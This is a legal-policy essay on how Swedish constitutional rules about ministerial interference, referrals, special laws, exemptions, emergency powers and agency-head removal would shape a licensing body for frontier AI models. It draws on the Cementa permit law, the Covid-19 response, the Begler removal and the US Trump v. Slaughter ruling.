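The Inspectorate of Strategic Products (ISP) decides whether Swedish companies may export military equipment. It may license an export only if there are security or defence policy reasons for it and it does not conflict with Sweden's foreign policy. If a case raises a question of principle or is otherwise of special importance, ISP must hand it to the government with its own opinion. A similar rule applies to dual-use products, which have both civilian and military uses and include some software.

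ISP thus handles the routine cases and judges for itself which ones are important enough to go to ministers. It is unclear whether the government could order it to hand over a particular case. On Petersson's reading, Article 2 leaves many procedural questions to the government, but an agency that judges whether a case is "of special importance" is also applying the law.

Ministers might not need to give an order, because an agency with an awkward case has its own reasons to pass it to the government. A ministry official could probably lawfully ask, as an informal contact, whether the agency sees a question of principle in the case, because an official who asks only that has expressed no view on the outcome.

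Environmental courts have a similar power. They can refer a case to the government if it concerns a public interest of exceptional importance that the opening article of the Environmental Code does not list. In its 2026 nuclear bill, the government expected that this might happen when new nuclear power conflicts with environmental interests, and thought it reasonable for ministers to settle such a case. A company that has chosen the new procedure, with its early approval, could therefore still have its project sent back to the government.

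In AI licensing, a rule meant for exceptional cases could easily come to cover most cases. The body would have few precedents in its first years, and almost every frontier model would have some ability that no earlier model had. Refusing a licence to a leading American developer would be of special importance in any ordinary sense, and granting one might be too.

Parliament could at least require disclosure. The government already reports to it every year on arms exports, and says the report has grown from a compilation of exports into a comprehensive account of export control policy. A licensing act could require a public list of the models the body had handed over to the government, with its opinion on each, so that readers could see when ministers had approved a model against its advice.

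### Foreign investment: an appeal that favours approval

Since 1 December 2023, anyone who plans to invest in a company with sensitive activities in Sweden has had to notify ISP. If ISP prohibits a foreign investment, the investor appeals to the government, not to a court. Article 2 does not prevent this, because the government replaces the agency's decision with its own when it decides an appeal.

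This is reasonable because a prohibition may rest on intelligence and on relations with another state, which ministers can reassess. Courts are badly placed to do so, as the Huawei case showed when the court of appeal accepted most of what the security agencies had told PTS. When parliament rewrote the rules on judicial review in 2006, it intended to reserve the limited kind of review for decisions so political that a court should not be able to change them.

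The problem is that this kind of appeal mostly makes decisions more lenient. Investors appeal only against prohibitions, so those are the cases ministers see, and the only change they can make is to allow the investment.

If drafters copied this arrangement for frontier models, ministers could allow the release of a model the licensing body had refused, but could not stop one it had wrongly approved. It would therefore be the wrong choice if parliament wanted the cabinet to be an extra safeguard against dangerous models. Each appeal would also come from a company that could promise or withdraw investments. A court would have to ignore those promises unless the statute made them relevant, but ministers would find them harder to ignore.

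### How Cementa got its permit

All these arrangements need a statute in place before the case arises. The Cementa case shows what can happen without one when the government dislikes the outcome.

Cementa makes cement from limestone it quarries at Slite, on the island of Gotland. Its ten-year permit was due to expire on 31 October 2021. The company applied for a new one in late 2017 and won in the Land and Environment Court in January 2020. On 6 July 2021 the Land and Environment Court of Appeal overturned that judgment and dismissed the application because the material on environmental effects was inadequate. On 25 August the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

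Cementa warned that most Swedish cement production could stop in November, according to Global Cement's *Swedish Supreme Court rejects application by Cementa to renew mining permit* (2021). The company had an interest in saying so, but reports to the government from the Geological Survey, the national housing agency and a consultancy also pointed to serious effects on housebuilding, infrastructure, wind power and jobs. Imports could not fill the gap quickly. Without a permit, Cementa might also have had to stop pumping water out of the quarries, and the flooding would have destroyed buildings and equipment needed to make cement.

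On Monday 30 August, the environment ministry sent out a draft law for comment, with a deadline that Friday. Parliament passed the law in September. It took effect on 15 October as a temporary chapter of the Environmental Code and lapsed on 1 January 2022.

Under the chapter, the government rather than a court examined certain applications to quarry limestone. The quarry had to be of national importance, and there had to be no other satisfactory way to meet society's need for limestone. The application could cover only stone that an existing permit included but that the company would not have time to extract before the permit expired (Regeringen, 2021).

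Cementa asked for a three-year permit. On 3 November the government exempted it from the normal environmental assessment, and on 18 November it granted a permit until the end of 2022. The government found that the quarrying did not satisfy the ordinary rule protecting one body of groundwater, but allowed it under an exception for important public interests. The company had lost in court because its evidence was insufficient, and ministers responded partly by requiring less evidence. They maintained that the remaining requirements were demanding and that they could assess the effects.

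The special law took Cementa out of the ordinary system only temporarily, which is much easier to defend than a permanent exception. A land and environment court later extended the permit by four years after finding that the company had now supplied enough supporting material, according to Fastighetstidningen's *Cementa får förlängt tillstånd*.

### The Council on Legislation's objections

In *Regeringsprövning av kalkstenstäkter i undantagsfall* (2021), the Council on Legislation (*Lagrådet*) refused to endorse the draft. It accepted that Sweden needed cement and that the government had reason to act quickly. But a few days were not enough for authorities to comment on a proposal that raised difficult questions of constitutional, EU and environmental law. The Council held that for this reason alone the draft could not form the basis of legislation.

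Its other main objection was that the law was not really a general rule. The constitution bars parliament from performing the tasks of courts and agencies, except where the fundamental laws or the Riksdag Act allow it. Lawyers infer from this that a statute must be general and not target a single person or company. One reason is that people can normally appeal an agency decision that concerns them, but not a statute.

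The Cementa law was worded generally, since it named no company, but Lagrådet thought the wording alone could not settle whether the law was general. It also considered how many people and companies a law could affect, how large an area it covered, how long it would last and how often it could be used. This law would last less than three months, a period chosen to suit Cementa, and its conditions fitted only Cementa's case. Lagrådet concluded that the law's purpose was to correct the result of one set of court proceedings, not to change the rules. On balance, it found that the law conflicted with the constitution, and it warned of damage to public trust in the legal system.

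The Council only advises, and the government went ahead with the law. It largely followed the Council's suggestions on wording, according to the Riksdag committee's report. The committee thought the rushed consultation was acceptable because the matter was urgent and there was a risk of serious harm to society.

Greenpeace and other environmental groups then challenged the government's permit, but the Supreme Administrative Court upheld it on 7 December 2022 in *HFD 2022 Ref 50*. The court judged whether the law was general essentially by its wording, which applied to everyone who quarried limestone in Sweden. It did not matter that only one company had used the law. The court also accepted the short consultation, noting that no rule sets a minimum length and that parliament had considered the complaint. By then the permit had 24 days left, so winning would have gained the groups little.

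### A law for one company in an industry with few companies

After this ruling, the requirement that laws be general offers little protection against a careful drafter, who in practice has to do little more than leave out the company's name. The Council's approach is a better way to find out what a law is for, but the court's is easier to apply. The court's approach also fits the constitution's instruction that judges reviewing a statute should remember that parliament is the people's foremost representative.

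That requirement is easy to meet when only a handful of firms build frontier models. A temporary law could let the government approve "general-purpose models that public hospitals already use and for which the developer has not been able to complete the required tests". Any developer could qualify in theory, but if the hospitals had all bought the same model, only its developer would qualify in practice.

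The small number of firms affected is not in itself a sign of abuse, because an honest licensing act would also affect very few companies, and its strictest rules might at first apply to a single model. Two of the Council's other observations are better grounds for suspicion. A law is suspect if it appears just after a company has lost its case, and more so if it also expires as soon as that company has what it needs.

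Besides its constitutional harm, such a law would disadvantage competitors that had paid for the required tests when their rival had not. Companies might also learn that they can survive a refusal by becoming indispensable first. Cementa had leverage because most of the country's cement supply depended on it and nobody could build a replacement in two months.

Pressure for a special law would probably be greatest after a suspension, because hospitals, banks and agencies would lose a model they already rely on, whereas refusing a new model changes nothing for its would-be users. Ministers would hear about a suspension within hours. The licensing body could reduce this pressure by requiring important users to have a fallback before it approved a model.

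An agency protected by Article 2 could not expect better treatment than the court received in the Cementa case. The constitution forbids anyone to determine a court's judgment in an individual case, but parliament worked around the court's decision without telling the judges how to rule, by giving the next decision to someone else.

### Exemptions from ordinances

The government does not need a special law to grant exemptions from ordinances, because Chapter 12, Article 8 already gives it that power. In the Riksdag's English text, the power also covers "provisions adopted in accordance with a Government decision", which would include regulations that an agency issues with the government's authorisation.

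Suppose the licensing act forbade "unacceptable" risks and an ordinance contained the safety criteria. One criterion might rule out any model that gave an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. The government could exempt one model from that criterion, and the licensing body would then have to decide whether the model's risk was "unacceptable" without the rule that gave the word a definite meaning.

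The government would have changed the rules that applied to the case without instructing the body to do anything, so it would be hard to call this a breach of Article 2. The developer would still have to persuade the body to license the model, and the body might refuse under the act alone. But an appeal court would probably ask why the body had refused a model for failing a requirement from which the government had just exempted it.

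Criteria in the body's own regulations, where specialists would most naturally put their technical thresholds, would be no safer if the body issued those regulations under the government's authorisation. The constitution requires those who perform public administration to be objective and treat everyone equally, so ministers would need a reason for favouring one developer, but national competitiveness or defence might well provide one.

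Criteria in a statute are stronger because only parliament can change them, whereas an exemption requires only a government decision. To change the criteria, the government would have to present a bill, normally consult the authorities concerned and win a vote. Cementa's law went from first draft to entry into force in less than seven weeks, but the government had to face a lot of public argument on the way.

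Tests for AI models go out of date within months, and parliament cannot pass a new act each time. It could instead specify in the act the kinds of harm a model must not make substantially easier, leave the test scores and methods to regulations, and forbid exemptions for individual models. The government could still change the ordinance for everyone, but then all developers would benefit and critics could see the new rule.

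An act cannot remove the government's power to grant clemency. Under Chapter 12, Article 9 of the Instrument of Government, the government may remit a criminal penalty, so it could cancel a fine on a developer that had released a model illegally. The release would still be illegal, but the prohibition would be less of a deterrent.

### The easiest way to the cabinet

The licensing body, as defined here, gets its decision-making power directly from an act of parliament. The requirements for ministers to take over one of its decisions would vary.

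| Route | What ministers would need | Who sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved decision | An act that gives approvals to the government from the start | The developer, by applying |
| Referral | A rule on cases of principle or special importance | The licensing body |
| Appeal to the government | An act that sends appeals to ministers instead of a court | A developer that has met with a refusal |
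| Special law | A majority in parliament and several weeks | The government |
| Exemption | Criteria outside the act, and no statutory bar on exemptions | The government, perhaps at the developer's request |

A reserved decision gives the cabinet the most power, but parliament would have to choose it openly when it created the system. A special law is slow compared with a 30-day review. Cementa got its permit 80 days after the first draft of its law, and a developer might have a newer model by then. An exemption changes the criteria but leaves the decision with the licensing body.

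Referral would be the easiest way to move a model approval to the cabinet. Once the referral rule exists, it needs no new law and no appeal against a refusal, and ministers can use it to stop a model as well as to approve one. It also looks like a modest change, since Sweden has long accepted referral for arms exports and the agency appears to remain in charge. The body could complete its tests, write its opinion and hand over the case within the 30 days. Only an emergency suspension would be too urgent to wait for a government meeting.

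The wording of the licensing act could make referral easier still. Swedish acts often give a power to "the government or the authority that the government designates", as the Nuclear Activities Act does for some licences. The government can then divide the cases by ordinance, which is where the referral rule for dual-use products is found. If the licensing act used the same phrase, ministers could adopt a referral rule at a single meeting, without asking parliament, and then decide the next important model's licence themselves.

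Parliament can prevent this by naming the licensing body in the act as the only authority that may approve a model. If it wants ministers to decide some cases, the act could list the grounds for referring a case to the government. It could also let the government refuse a model that the body considers safe, but not approve one that the body considers unsafe.

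## The Covid-19 pandemic: urgent technical decisions and the limits of leaving them to an agency

If an act names the licensing body as the only authority that may approve or suspend a model, ministers depend on it to act in time. Sweden's government depended on an agency in a similar way for most of 2020, when the Public Health Agency led the work against Covid-19. Several ministers described that relationship by pointing to the Swedish model of independent agencies. The ban on ministerial interference applies to decisions in particular cases, and the measures that mattered in the pandemic were not of that kind, so, contrary to a common argument, the ban mostly did not prevent ministers from acting. It would apply to the suspension of a model, which is a decision in a particular case.

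### What the agency did and what the government did

The Public Health Agency assessed the risk of infection, gave advice and asked the government for regulations. On 10 March 2020 it raised its assessment of the risk of community transmission from moderate to very high. Its advice relied on people following it voluntarily, and its wording often left them to interpret it. Restaurant guests, for example, were to keep "a sensible distance" from each other.

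According to the Coronavirus Commission (2022), the official inquiry into Sweden's handling of the pandemic, the government issued binding rules essentially without delay, usually at the agency's request. Ministers also took an active part in deciding to keep preschools and compulsory schools open. In late autumn 2020 they introduced some restrictions that the agency had not requested.

| Measure | Who took it | Did the ban apply? |
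|---|---|---|
| Advice on distance, travel and working from home | Public Health Agency | No, because it was general advice |
| Risk assessments and scenarios | Public Health Agency | No, because they decided nobody's case |
| Limit of 50 people at public gatherings, from 29 March 2020 | Government | No, because it was a general rule |
| Limit of eight people and a ban on alcohol sales in restaurants, late autumn 2020 | Government | No, for the same reason |
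| Temporary Pandemic Act, in force January 2021 | Parliament | No, because it was legislation |
| Support schemes for businesses | Government and parliament | No for the schemes, yes for an agency's decision on one company's application |

An order to close one named restaurant would also have been a protected case, but nobody attributes the first wave to ministers' inability to make such an order. The government could have told the agency to replace "a sensible distance" with two metres, and the agency would have had a duty to obey. Whether ministers should overrule specialists on such a point is a separate question. The Communicable Diseases Act required measures to be based on science and proven experience.

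The more serious legal obstacle was a shortage of statutes. Rules that restrict what people may do normally require an act of parliament, or an act that authorises the government to make them. Johan Hirschfeldt, a former appeal court president, writes in a 2026 article on the constitution in troubled times (*Regeringsformen*) that the pandemic showed the government's power to issue ordinances was not enough, because the underlying legislation had gaps. In mid-March 2020, for example, no law yet allowed a minister to close every shopping centre.

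Large-scale testing stalled because the self-governing regions, which were responsible for it, argued with the state about responsibility and funding until the first wave was over.

The government acted much faster on the economy. On 11 March 2020, the day after the agency raised its risk assessment, the government and its support parties announced an extra budget. Several more followed, and the state used only half of the more than 300 billion kronor it had set aside for pandemic measures that year. The same cabinet, under the same constitution, accepted imprecision for the sake of speed when spending money but waited for its expert agency when restricting contact between people. The ban does not easily explain this difference. Its reputation may still have mattered, since ministers who believe they must not steer an agency will behave as if the rule were broader than it is.

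### Dependence on one agency

The Coronavirus Commission found that the government had relied too one-sidedly on the Public Health Agency's assessments, for which one person, the director-general, was ultimately responsible. The agency led the response until at least November 2020, and the government had no objection. In April the government published a "strategy" on its website, but ministers had never formally adopted it. In July they settled for three scenarios covering a whole year and did not ask for regular analyses until late November.

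According to the Commission, Sweden should have introduced a temporary entry ban by mid-March 2020 and temporarily closed some indoor meeting places, including restaurants and shopping centres, at about the same time. It found it remarkable that the limit of 50 people took until 29 March. On 8 October, ministers received information pointing to a worse situation than the agency's own worst-case scenario. The Commission thought they should have introduced and planned further measures immediately. Work on the Pandemic Act had begun only in August, and getting it into force in January took a special effort in late December.

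The Commission traced much of the delay to how the agency handled uncertainty. The agency wanted evidence before it recommended intrusive measures. The Commission argued instead for a precautionary principle, under which decision-makers act against a threat first and adjust as they learn more. It compared this to a fire service that sends enough crews for a fairly large fire and recalls some if the fire turns out to be small.

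It did not accept the administrative model as an excuse. It wrote that the government has "quite far-reaching control" over agencies and could have overcome the obstacles to leading. Some of those obstacles were inside the Government Offices. The crisis secretariat, which had moved from the Prime Minister's Office to the Ministry of Justice, could not get information directly from the agencies under the health ministry.

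Lena Hallengren, the minister for health and social affairs, told The Local that she rejected criticism that the government should have sought other experts' views instead of relying solely on the agency. The prime minister, Stefan Löfven, tried to take more of a lead from late October, according to the same article.

Some of the Commission's own findings support the agency's defenders. Sweden's excess mortality over 2020 and 2021 combined was among the lowest in Europe, although its death rates in spring 2020 were at times among the highest. The Commission thought that relying on voluntary advice was fundamentally correct and was not convinced that long or repeated lockdowns were necessary. Mobile phone data in the Coronavirus Commission's *Sweden in the pandemic* (2021) also show that people began moving around much less in March 2020 before the agency called on them to work from home.

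These points support Sweden's policy more than the way Sweden made it. A low death toll over two years cannot show that ministers were right to take nearly all their advice from one agency. The Commission wanted ministers to hear from researchers who disagreed with the agency, so that they could see how uncertain its assessments were, but it did not ask them to settle scientific disputes.

### How quickly ministers can meet

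The government can decide within hours if it has the legal power. A decision requires five ministers, who must meet in person. Lawyers have not accepted decisions by telephone or by circulating papers, and Hirschfeldt assumes that the same goes for video. But he reports that the routines for calling ministers together at short notice, even at odd hours, can work well. The constitution also requires the government to gather information from the authorities concerned before it decides, but what this requires depends on the circumstances.

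In 2008 an inquiry into the constitution considered letting fewer than five ministers decide in an emergency, but unanimously rejected the idea. If five ministers could not meet, those who could would have to take the necessary decisions anyway and hope that the later constitutional review accepted that this had been necessary. Hirschfeldt thinks the question may deserve another look now that Sweden is in NATO and needs to decide faster. He also sees a reason for caution, because several parties would probably share power in a severe crisis and a very small group of ministers might leave some of them out.

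As an exception for certain military matters, the defence minister may already decide alone, under the prime minister's supervision, how statutes and government decisions are carried out within the armed forces. An act lists the types of matter covered, which include mobilisation, access for foreign state vessels and exercises by foreign troops on Swedish territory. Hirschfeldt asks whether this procedure should cover more of civil defence or other crises, but stresses that he has not studied the practical need.

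A civilian developer's licence would fall outside the exception because it has no connection with military activity. Widening the exception would not help, because Article 2 binds the whole government.

### Whether an emergency lifts the ban

No peacetime emergency suspends the ban on ministerial interference. Parliament has just changed the constitution to deal with severe peacetime crises but left the ban, in Article 2, unchanged. The final vote on 11 November 2026 was 322 to 21 (Teige 2026, *Who Holds Power in a Swedish Crisis?*), and the changes take effect on 1 January 2027.

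The amendments allow parliament, by three quarters of the votes cast, to give the government special powers to make rules in such a crisis. The government may activate the powers itself if it obviously cannot wait, but must then ask parliament as soon as possible to approve the decision. If delay would do considerable harm to important public interests, the government may even issue rules that normally require an act, without an act authorising it to do so. According to *Stärkt konstitutionell beredskap*, Konstitutionsutskottet's committee report on the proposal, these rules may last no more than three months. They lapse if the government does not submit them to parliament within a week, or if parliament does not then approve them within a month, again by three quarters of the votes cast.

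The Green Party's committee member objected that such rules could restrict people's rights for up to a month before parliament voted on them, and that nothing specifically stopped the government from repeating a measure parliament had rejected. The Left Party's member wanted a stronger role for the Council on Legislation, which will not review these emergency rules in advance.

These powers cover general rules, and the government may not use them to amend the constitution. It could perhaps forbid, the same day, the public offering of any model with a certain dangerous ability, but it could not order the licensing body to suspend one developer's model. A bolder government might issue a temporary rule that transferred all suspension decisions to itself, much as the Cementa law did with quarry permits. Such a rule would be of doubtful validity if an act names the licensing body as the only authority,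 because under Chapter 8, Article 18 only an act can amend an act. An imminent threat to the power supply might amount to a severe crisis, but a single report of a dangerous answer from a model hardly would.

Hirschfeldt refers to two wartime provisions as a possible qualification to agencies' independence, though neither explicitly lifts Article 2. If war prevents the government from carrying out its duties, parliament may determine the government's "working procedures" (Chapter 15, Article 4, in the Riksdag's translation). It could then introduce ministerial rule, in the sense that one minister decides for the government. If neither parliament nor its smaller War Delegation can function, the government may take over parliament's tasks and introduce ministerial rule itself. Both provisions require actual war, not just a danger of war.

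Ministers would have less need to lift the ban on interference in wartime, because they could take the case away from the agency. If Sweden is at war or in danger of war, a 1988 act allows the government to move an agency's tasks to another agency or order that nobody perform them, and to transfer staff. In September 2025, the government appointed an inquiry to review these rules (Regeringen, *En ändamålsenlig och effektiv styrning av förvaltningsmyndigheter under krig och krigsrelaterade förhållanden*, 2025).

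Hirschfeldt also wants lawyers to re-examine Article 2 itself as part of preparing for crises. He worries that "application of law" could come to cover far too much. For example, the Budget Act requires agencies to manage their money well, so on a very broad reading almost any decision in an individual case about an agency's money would count as applying the law. Even if parliament narrowed "application of law", a decision to suspend a model would still be protected, because it exercises public authority over the developer.

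In the same article, Hirschfeldt supports a proposal by Carl-Henrik Ehrenkrona, a former head of legal affairs at the foreign ministry, for an inquiry into how agencies handle cases with serious consequences for foreign and security policy. Ehrenkrona thinks foreign and security policy interests must override agencies' independence in exceptional cases, and suggests rules that require agencies to refer such cases to the government. He expects this to need legislation, probably at constitutional level. For now, Hirschfeldt thinks ministries and agencies need more informal contact in a crisis than in normal times, within the usual limits. During the pandemic, the health ministry's state secretary met the heads of the two main health agencies at lunchtime almost every day. Daily meetings about a pending suspension would make those limits hard to keep.

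### Suspending a model within hours

The US government's suspension of Anthropic's models in 2026 shows that a state may want to stop a model already in use. Suppose a user finds late one Saturday that a model approved by the Swedish licensing body gives working help with an attack on the power grid. The hours below are assumptions, chosen to show where time would be lost.

| Hours after the report | What happens | What must already exist |
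|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | The duty officer receives the report, calls specialists and asks the developer for its logs | A staffed emergency line and a developer contact who answers at night |
| 1 to 4 | Specialists reproduce the answers in a closed environment and ask a grid expert whether the attack would work | Test access to the model, and staff with security clearance |
| 4 to 5 | The on-call decision-maker suspends the model for 72 hours and records the reasons | A power to make interim decisions, and delegated authority to use it |
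| 5 to 6 | The developer receives the decision and blocks access | Immediate effect, electronic service and a penalty for ignoring the order |
| 6 to 30 | The developer replies and proposes a narrower fix | Staff who can test the fix on a Sunday |
| 30 to 54 | A court decides whether to lift the suspension while the appeal continues | A judge on call and a statutory deadline |
| By 77 | The body extends the suspension, replaces it with conditions or lets it lapse | A panel that can meet on the third day |

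The most important item is the interim power, which needs a lower standard of proof than a permanent decision. If the body had to prove that a model was dangerous before acting, it would have to wait for evidence, as the Public Health Agency chose to do in early 2020. The act could allow a 72-hour suspension on reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm and require a fuller investigation for anything longer. A precautionary suspension is easier to defend when it ends automatically, because officials then have to justify continuing it.

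Someone must also have the authority to sign decisions at night. The Commission criticised Sweden for depending so much on one director-general, and an on-call system puts one official in a similar position. This is unavoidable for a few hours. The act could limit the problem by having several people decide on any extension, including at least one outside specialist who had no part in the first decision. The on-call official should not need a ministry's permission, or feel that it would be wise to ask for it.

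Ordinary Swedish administrative law would help to some extent. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency may put a decision into effect immediately, and skip the usual hearing of the party, when an important public interest requires it. But the licensing act should state both powers expressly, because the developer's lawyers will otherwise dispute them in the first hours. It should also give the developer quick access to a judge. Administrative courts can suspend an agency's decision while they examine an appeal, as one did with parts of PTS's decision before the 5G auction, but a 72-hour suspension ordered by the licensing body could end before a court working at its normal pace had read the file.

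A suspension works best when the model runs on the developer's own servers. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, people may already have copies that no order can recall. The body could then do little more than stop the developer from distributing more copies and warn the grid operators. Models that anyone can download therefore need most of their scrutiny before release.

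### When the body is wrong or slow

If the body suspends a safe model by mistake, ministers cannot order it to lift the suspension, even if hospitals complain. The suspension could do considerable damage over a weekend, but the remedy is reasonably good because the developer has a strong reason to appeal and a court can act within the deadline.

Hesitation is harder to correct. Suppose six hours have passed, the specialists disagree about whether the attack would work, and the on-call official wants to wait until Monday. No one can appeal, because the licensing body has not made a decision. The people who might lose their electricity have no practical way to make it act, and ministers may not tell it to suspend the model.

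Ministers could ask the developer to switch the model off voluntarily. Five of them could also meet that night and order the body to open a case if it had not done so, as the government lawfully did with the road agency's motorway plans. If the act said nothing about timing, they could probably set a deadline. But an order at three in the morning to decide by six would leave little doubt about what the government wanted, and it might breach the ban if "determine" is read broadly.

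The pandemic is a reason not to expect much from a ministerial power to command the licensing body in emergencies. Ministers could have changed the Public Health Agency's course in spring 2020 but did not, largely because they had no other assessment to compare with the agency's. A minister who is told in an AI emergency that the specialists are divided would probably wait too.

A better safeguard is to decide in advance what happens when officials cannot agree. The act could suspend a model automatically if two independent teams had reproduced a listed kind of dangerous behaviour and the licensing body had not ruled within, say, six hours. Requiring two teams would make it harder for a competitor to take a model offline with a false report. The rule would sometimes suspend a harmless model for a weekend, and parliament would have to accept that openly.

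Parliament could also give the government its own power to suspend a released model once, for no more than 72 hours. Like other powers that parliament reserves for the government, this would not breach Article 2. Ministers might misuse it against a developer they disliked, or to favour a domestic competitor, so the act should require written reasons and allow immediate court review. Ministers should not be able to use the power to loosen restrictions on a model. After 72 hours, the licensing body would have to decide for itself whether to extend the suspension or let the model return.

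## Control through agency heads, budgets and general rules

An act could keep ministers out of every licensing case and still leave them free to replace the head of the licensing body, cut its budget and rewrite its general rules. In April 2018 the Swedish government removed the head of one of the country's largest agencies about three years before the end of the term. Article 2 did not prevent this, because choosing who runs an agency does not determine how it decides a particular case.

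### The removal of Ann-Marie Begler

The Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, decides who receives sickness benefit. Ann-Marie Begler became its director-general in September 2015, for a term due to run until 2021. On 27 April 2018, less than five months before a general election, the government decided to employ her in the Government Offices instead, from 1 May.

Annika Strandhäll, the minister responsible, said at a press conference that day that Begler had done her job well, but that the agency was entering a new phase and needed new leadership. She said it also had to strike a better balance between its two statutory tasks of deciding on benefits and working with employers, health care and other agencies to help sick people return to work. In May she told Svenska Dagbladet that Begler had not delivered on the second task. Begler told Dagens Nyheter that the government feared losing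 the election over bad publicity about some of the agency's decisions. Strandhäll called this Begler's own interpretation.

Konstitutionsutskottet, the Committee on the Constitution, examined the case in 2019, and its report also sets out the law. Under the Public Employment Act, the government cannot give notice to an agency head on a fixed term. It may move the head to another state post of the same kind if this is necessary for organisational reasons or otherwise for the good of the agency. The head has three weeks to sue, and the move normally cannot take effect until a court has settled the matter or that time has run out. Only exceptional reasons justify an immediate move. The bill behind these rules, which date from 1987, gave as examples large sums at stake and an agency whose leadership was generally unacceptable.

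The government changed its legal explanation during the inquiry. In February 2019 the ministry gave the committee its reasons for moving Begler. In March it said it had not used the transfer rules, so the question of exceptional reasons had never come up. According to Strandhäll, Begler had agreed that she could not stay without the government's confidence. Begler said she first heard of the removal on the evening of 25 April and asked the next day what the exceptional reasons were. She received only a decision about her new job.

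The committee found that Begler was moved against her will, that she got no reasons when she asked, and that nobody could produce any documents about the move. It held that the government needs objectively acceptable reasons to move an agency head, and must prepare the decision just as carefully when the head agrees to leave. Where an agency has a board, as Försäkringskassan did, the ministry must also involve the board. Strandhäll was responsible for these failings. But the committee did not rule on whether the election was the real motive, or whether poor cooperation was a good enough reason. It had no power to give Begler her job back.

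Decent evidence supports the official reason. The government had given the agency eight formal assignments about cooperation during Begler's time, and in May 2017 the main employers' confederation and the association of municipalities and regions had complained in writing about the agency's conduct. Other complaints were closer to the agency's legal judgement. Strandhäll thought the agency gave the ministry too little warning of coming decisions, and Begler said she was unwilling to share such information before the agency had finished its preparation. Agneta Karlsson, Strandhäll's state secretary, told the committee that the agency should have said more when it changed its interpretation of the law, so that the ministry could consider amending the law.

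A ministry has good reason to want that information. But the head of a licensing body who had refused licences for several models could lose the job for "poor cooperation with industry", and it would be very hard to prove that the refusals were the real reason.

Sources disagree about how freely the government may use the transfer rules. In 2010 the committee called them an exception for untenable situations that nobody could foresee when the government appointed the head. A government inquiry concluded in 2011 that ministers could in practice use them more or less as they liked, because lack of confidence could itself count as an objective reason. Begler did not sue, and the 2011 inquiry noted that no court had ever reviewed a transfer.

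### How often heads leave after a change of government

Begler lost her post under the same government that had appointed her, but political scientists have mostly studied how new governments treat their opponents' appointees. Dahlström and Holmgren, in *The Political Dynamics of Bureaucratic Turnover*, traced the careers of all Swedish agency heads between 1960 and 2014. They found that heads were considerably more likely to leave after the opposing side took power, even though they served fixed terms and the constitution protected their agencies' decisions.

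According to the researchers, a new government changes both whom ministers want in the post and which officials want to stay. The higher turnover reflects both, so the study does not show that ministers pushed all these people out. Power changed sides only six times in those 55 years, so the pattern rests on few transitions. A departure also does not show that the agency later decided cases differently. Askim, Bach and Christensen (2022) point out that studies of merit-based civil services, such as those of Britain, Denmark and Sweden, contradict each other. Some find more turnover after political change, while others find no effect or less turnover.

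Formal transfers are rarer than these departures. For the committee's 2017/18 review, the government reported that it had transferred about three agency heads a year over the previous five years, and that it usually does not state its reasons in the decisions. This count depends on what the government calls a transfer, and it later insisted that Begler's case was not one.

A new government can also abolish or weaken the agency itself. Holmgren (2017), in *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, followed all Swedish agencies over the same period and found that they were considerably more likely to be terminated when an ideological opponent of the government had appointed their heads. Holmgren's thesis, *Partisan Politics and Institutional Choice in Public Bureaucracies*, adds that agencies are more likely to lose powers and resources after such a change of government.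 A government that disliked an agency's work might have reorganised it whoever led it, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of the appointment. Still, making the head of the licensing body harder to remove may not protect the body, because ministers who cannot replace the head may decide to merge the body with another agency.

### What American commissioners lost in June 2026

The United States long protected agency officials from removal instead of protecting their individual decisions from interference. Five commissioners with seven-year terms run the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. Under its statute, the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, reasoning that the FTC's work was mostly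 a kind of lawmaking and judging and not truly executive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, courts at first applied the ruling broadly to multi-member boards, but later cases narrowed it.

In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and cited none of the grounds for removal listed in the statute. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed this in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. It struck down the FTC's removal rule as contrary to the separation of powers and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

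The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who can be responsible for subordinates only if he can remove them. It found that the FTC exercises this power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on behalf of the United States. The ruling applies to everyone under the president's "general administrative control", which must cover many agencies besides the FTC. The Court had already issued emergency rulings that let Trump dismiss members of the National Labor Relations Board, the Merit Systems Protection Board and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

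The opinion does not decide the position of judges on specialised courts such as the Tax Court. It also leaves open an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to the extent that it follows the tradition of the early national banks, which influenced monetary policy without being fully under the president's control. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld a narrow protection for the Federal Reserve's governors on the basis of that history, according to Jones Day (2026). The immediate problem in that case was that the administration had not let the governor, Lisa Cook, argue her case before Trump fired her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). It is still undecided how much executive power the Federal Reserve may exercise while its governors have this protection.

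An American agency that refused or suspended frontier models would be enforcing a statute against private companies, which the U.S. Supreme Court treats as executive power without qualification. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, reviews the main proposals for an American AI regulator and concludes that each ends with an official whom the president can fire at will. He also states that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, which goes a little further than the Court's opinion. Congress may still create independent bodies to assist with its own work, so a body that only tested models and reported the results to Congress could perhaps keep its protection from presidential removal. Swedish law does the reverse, since Article 2 protects the binding decision to stop a model but leaves tests and advice largely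 open to instruction.

### Protecting the decision or the official

Swedish ministers may not dictate an agency's decision, but they may replace the agency's head. A head who refuses a minister's instruction has constitutional backing but may lose the post a few weeks later. The older American model had no general ban on the president telling commissioners what he wanted, but it protected those who displeased him, so a commissioner could refuse and stay until the term ended.

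Being moved is a mild threat to a Swedish agency head, who would keep a state job. Replacing the head is a clumsy way to influence a single application, because the body must decide it within 30 days and the new head is just as free to refuse instructions in a particular case. Replacement works much better for changing how the body treats all future models, since the government can appoint someone whose views it already knows and doesn't need to give instructions.

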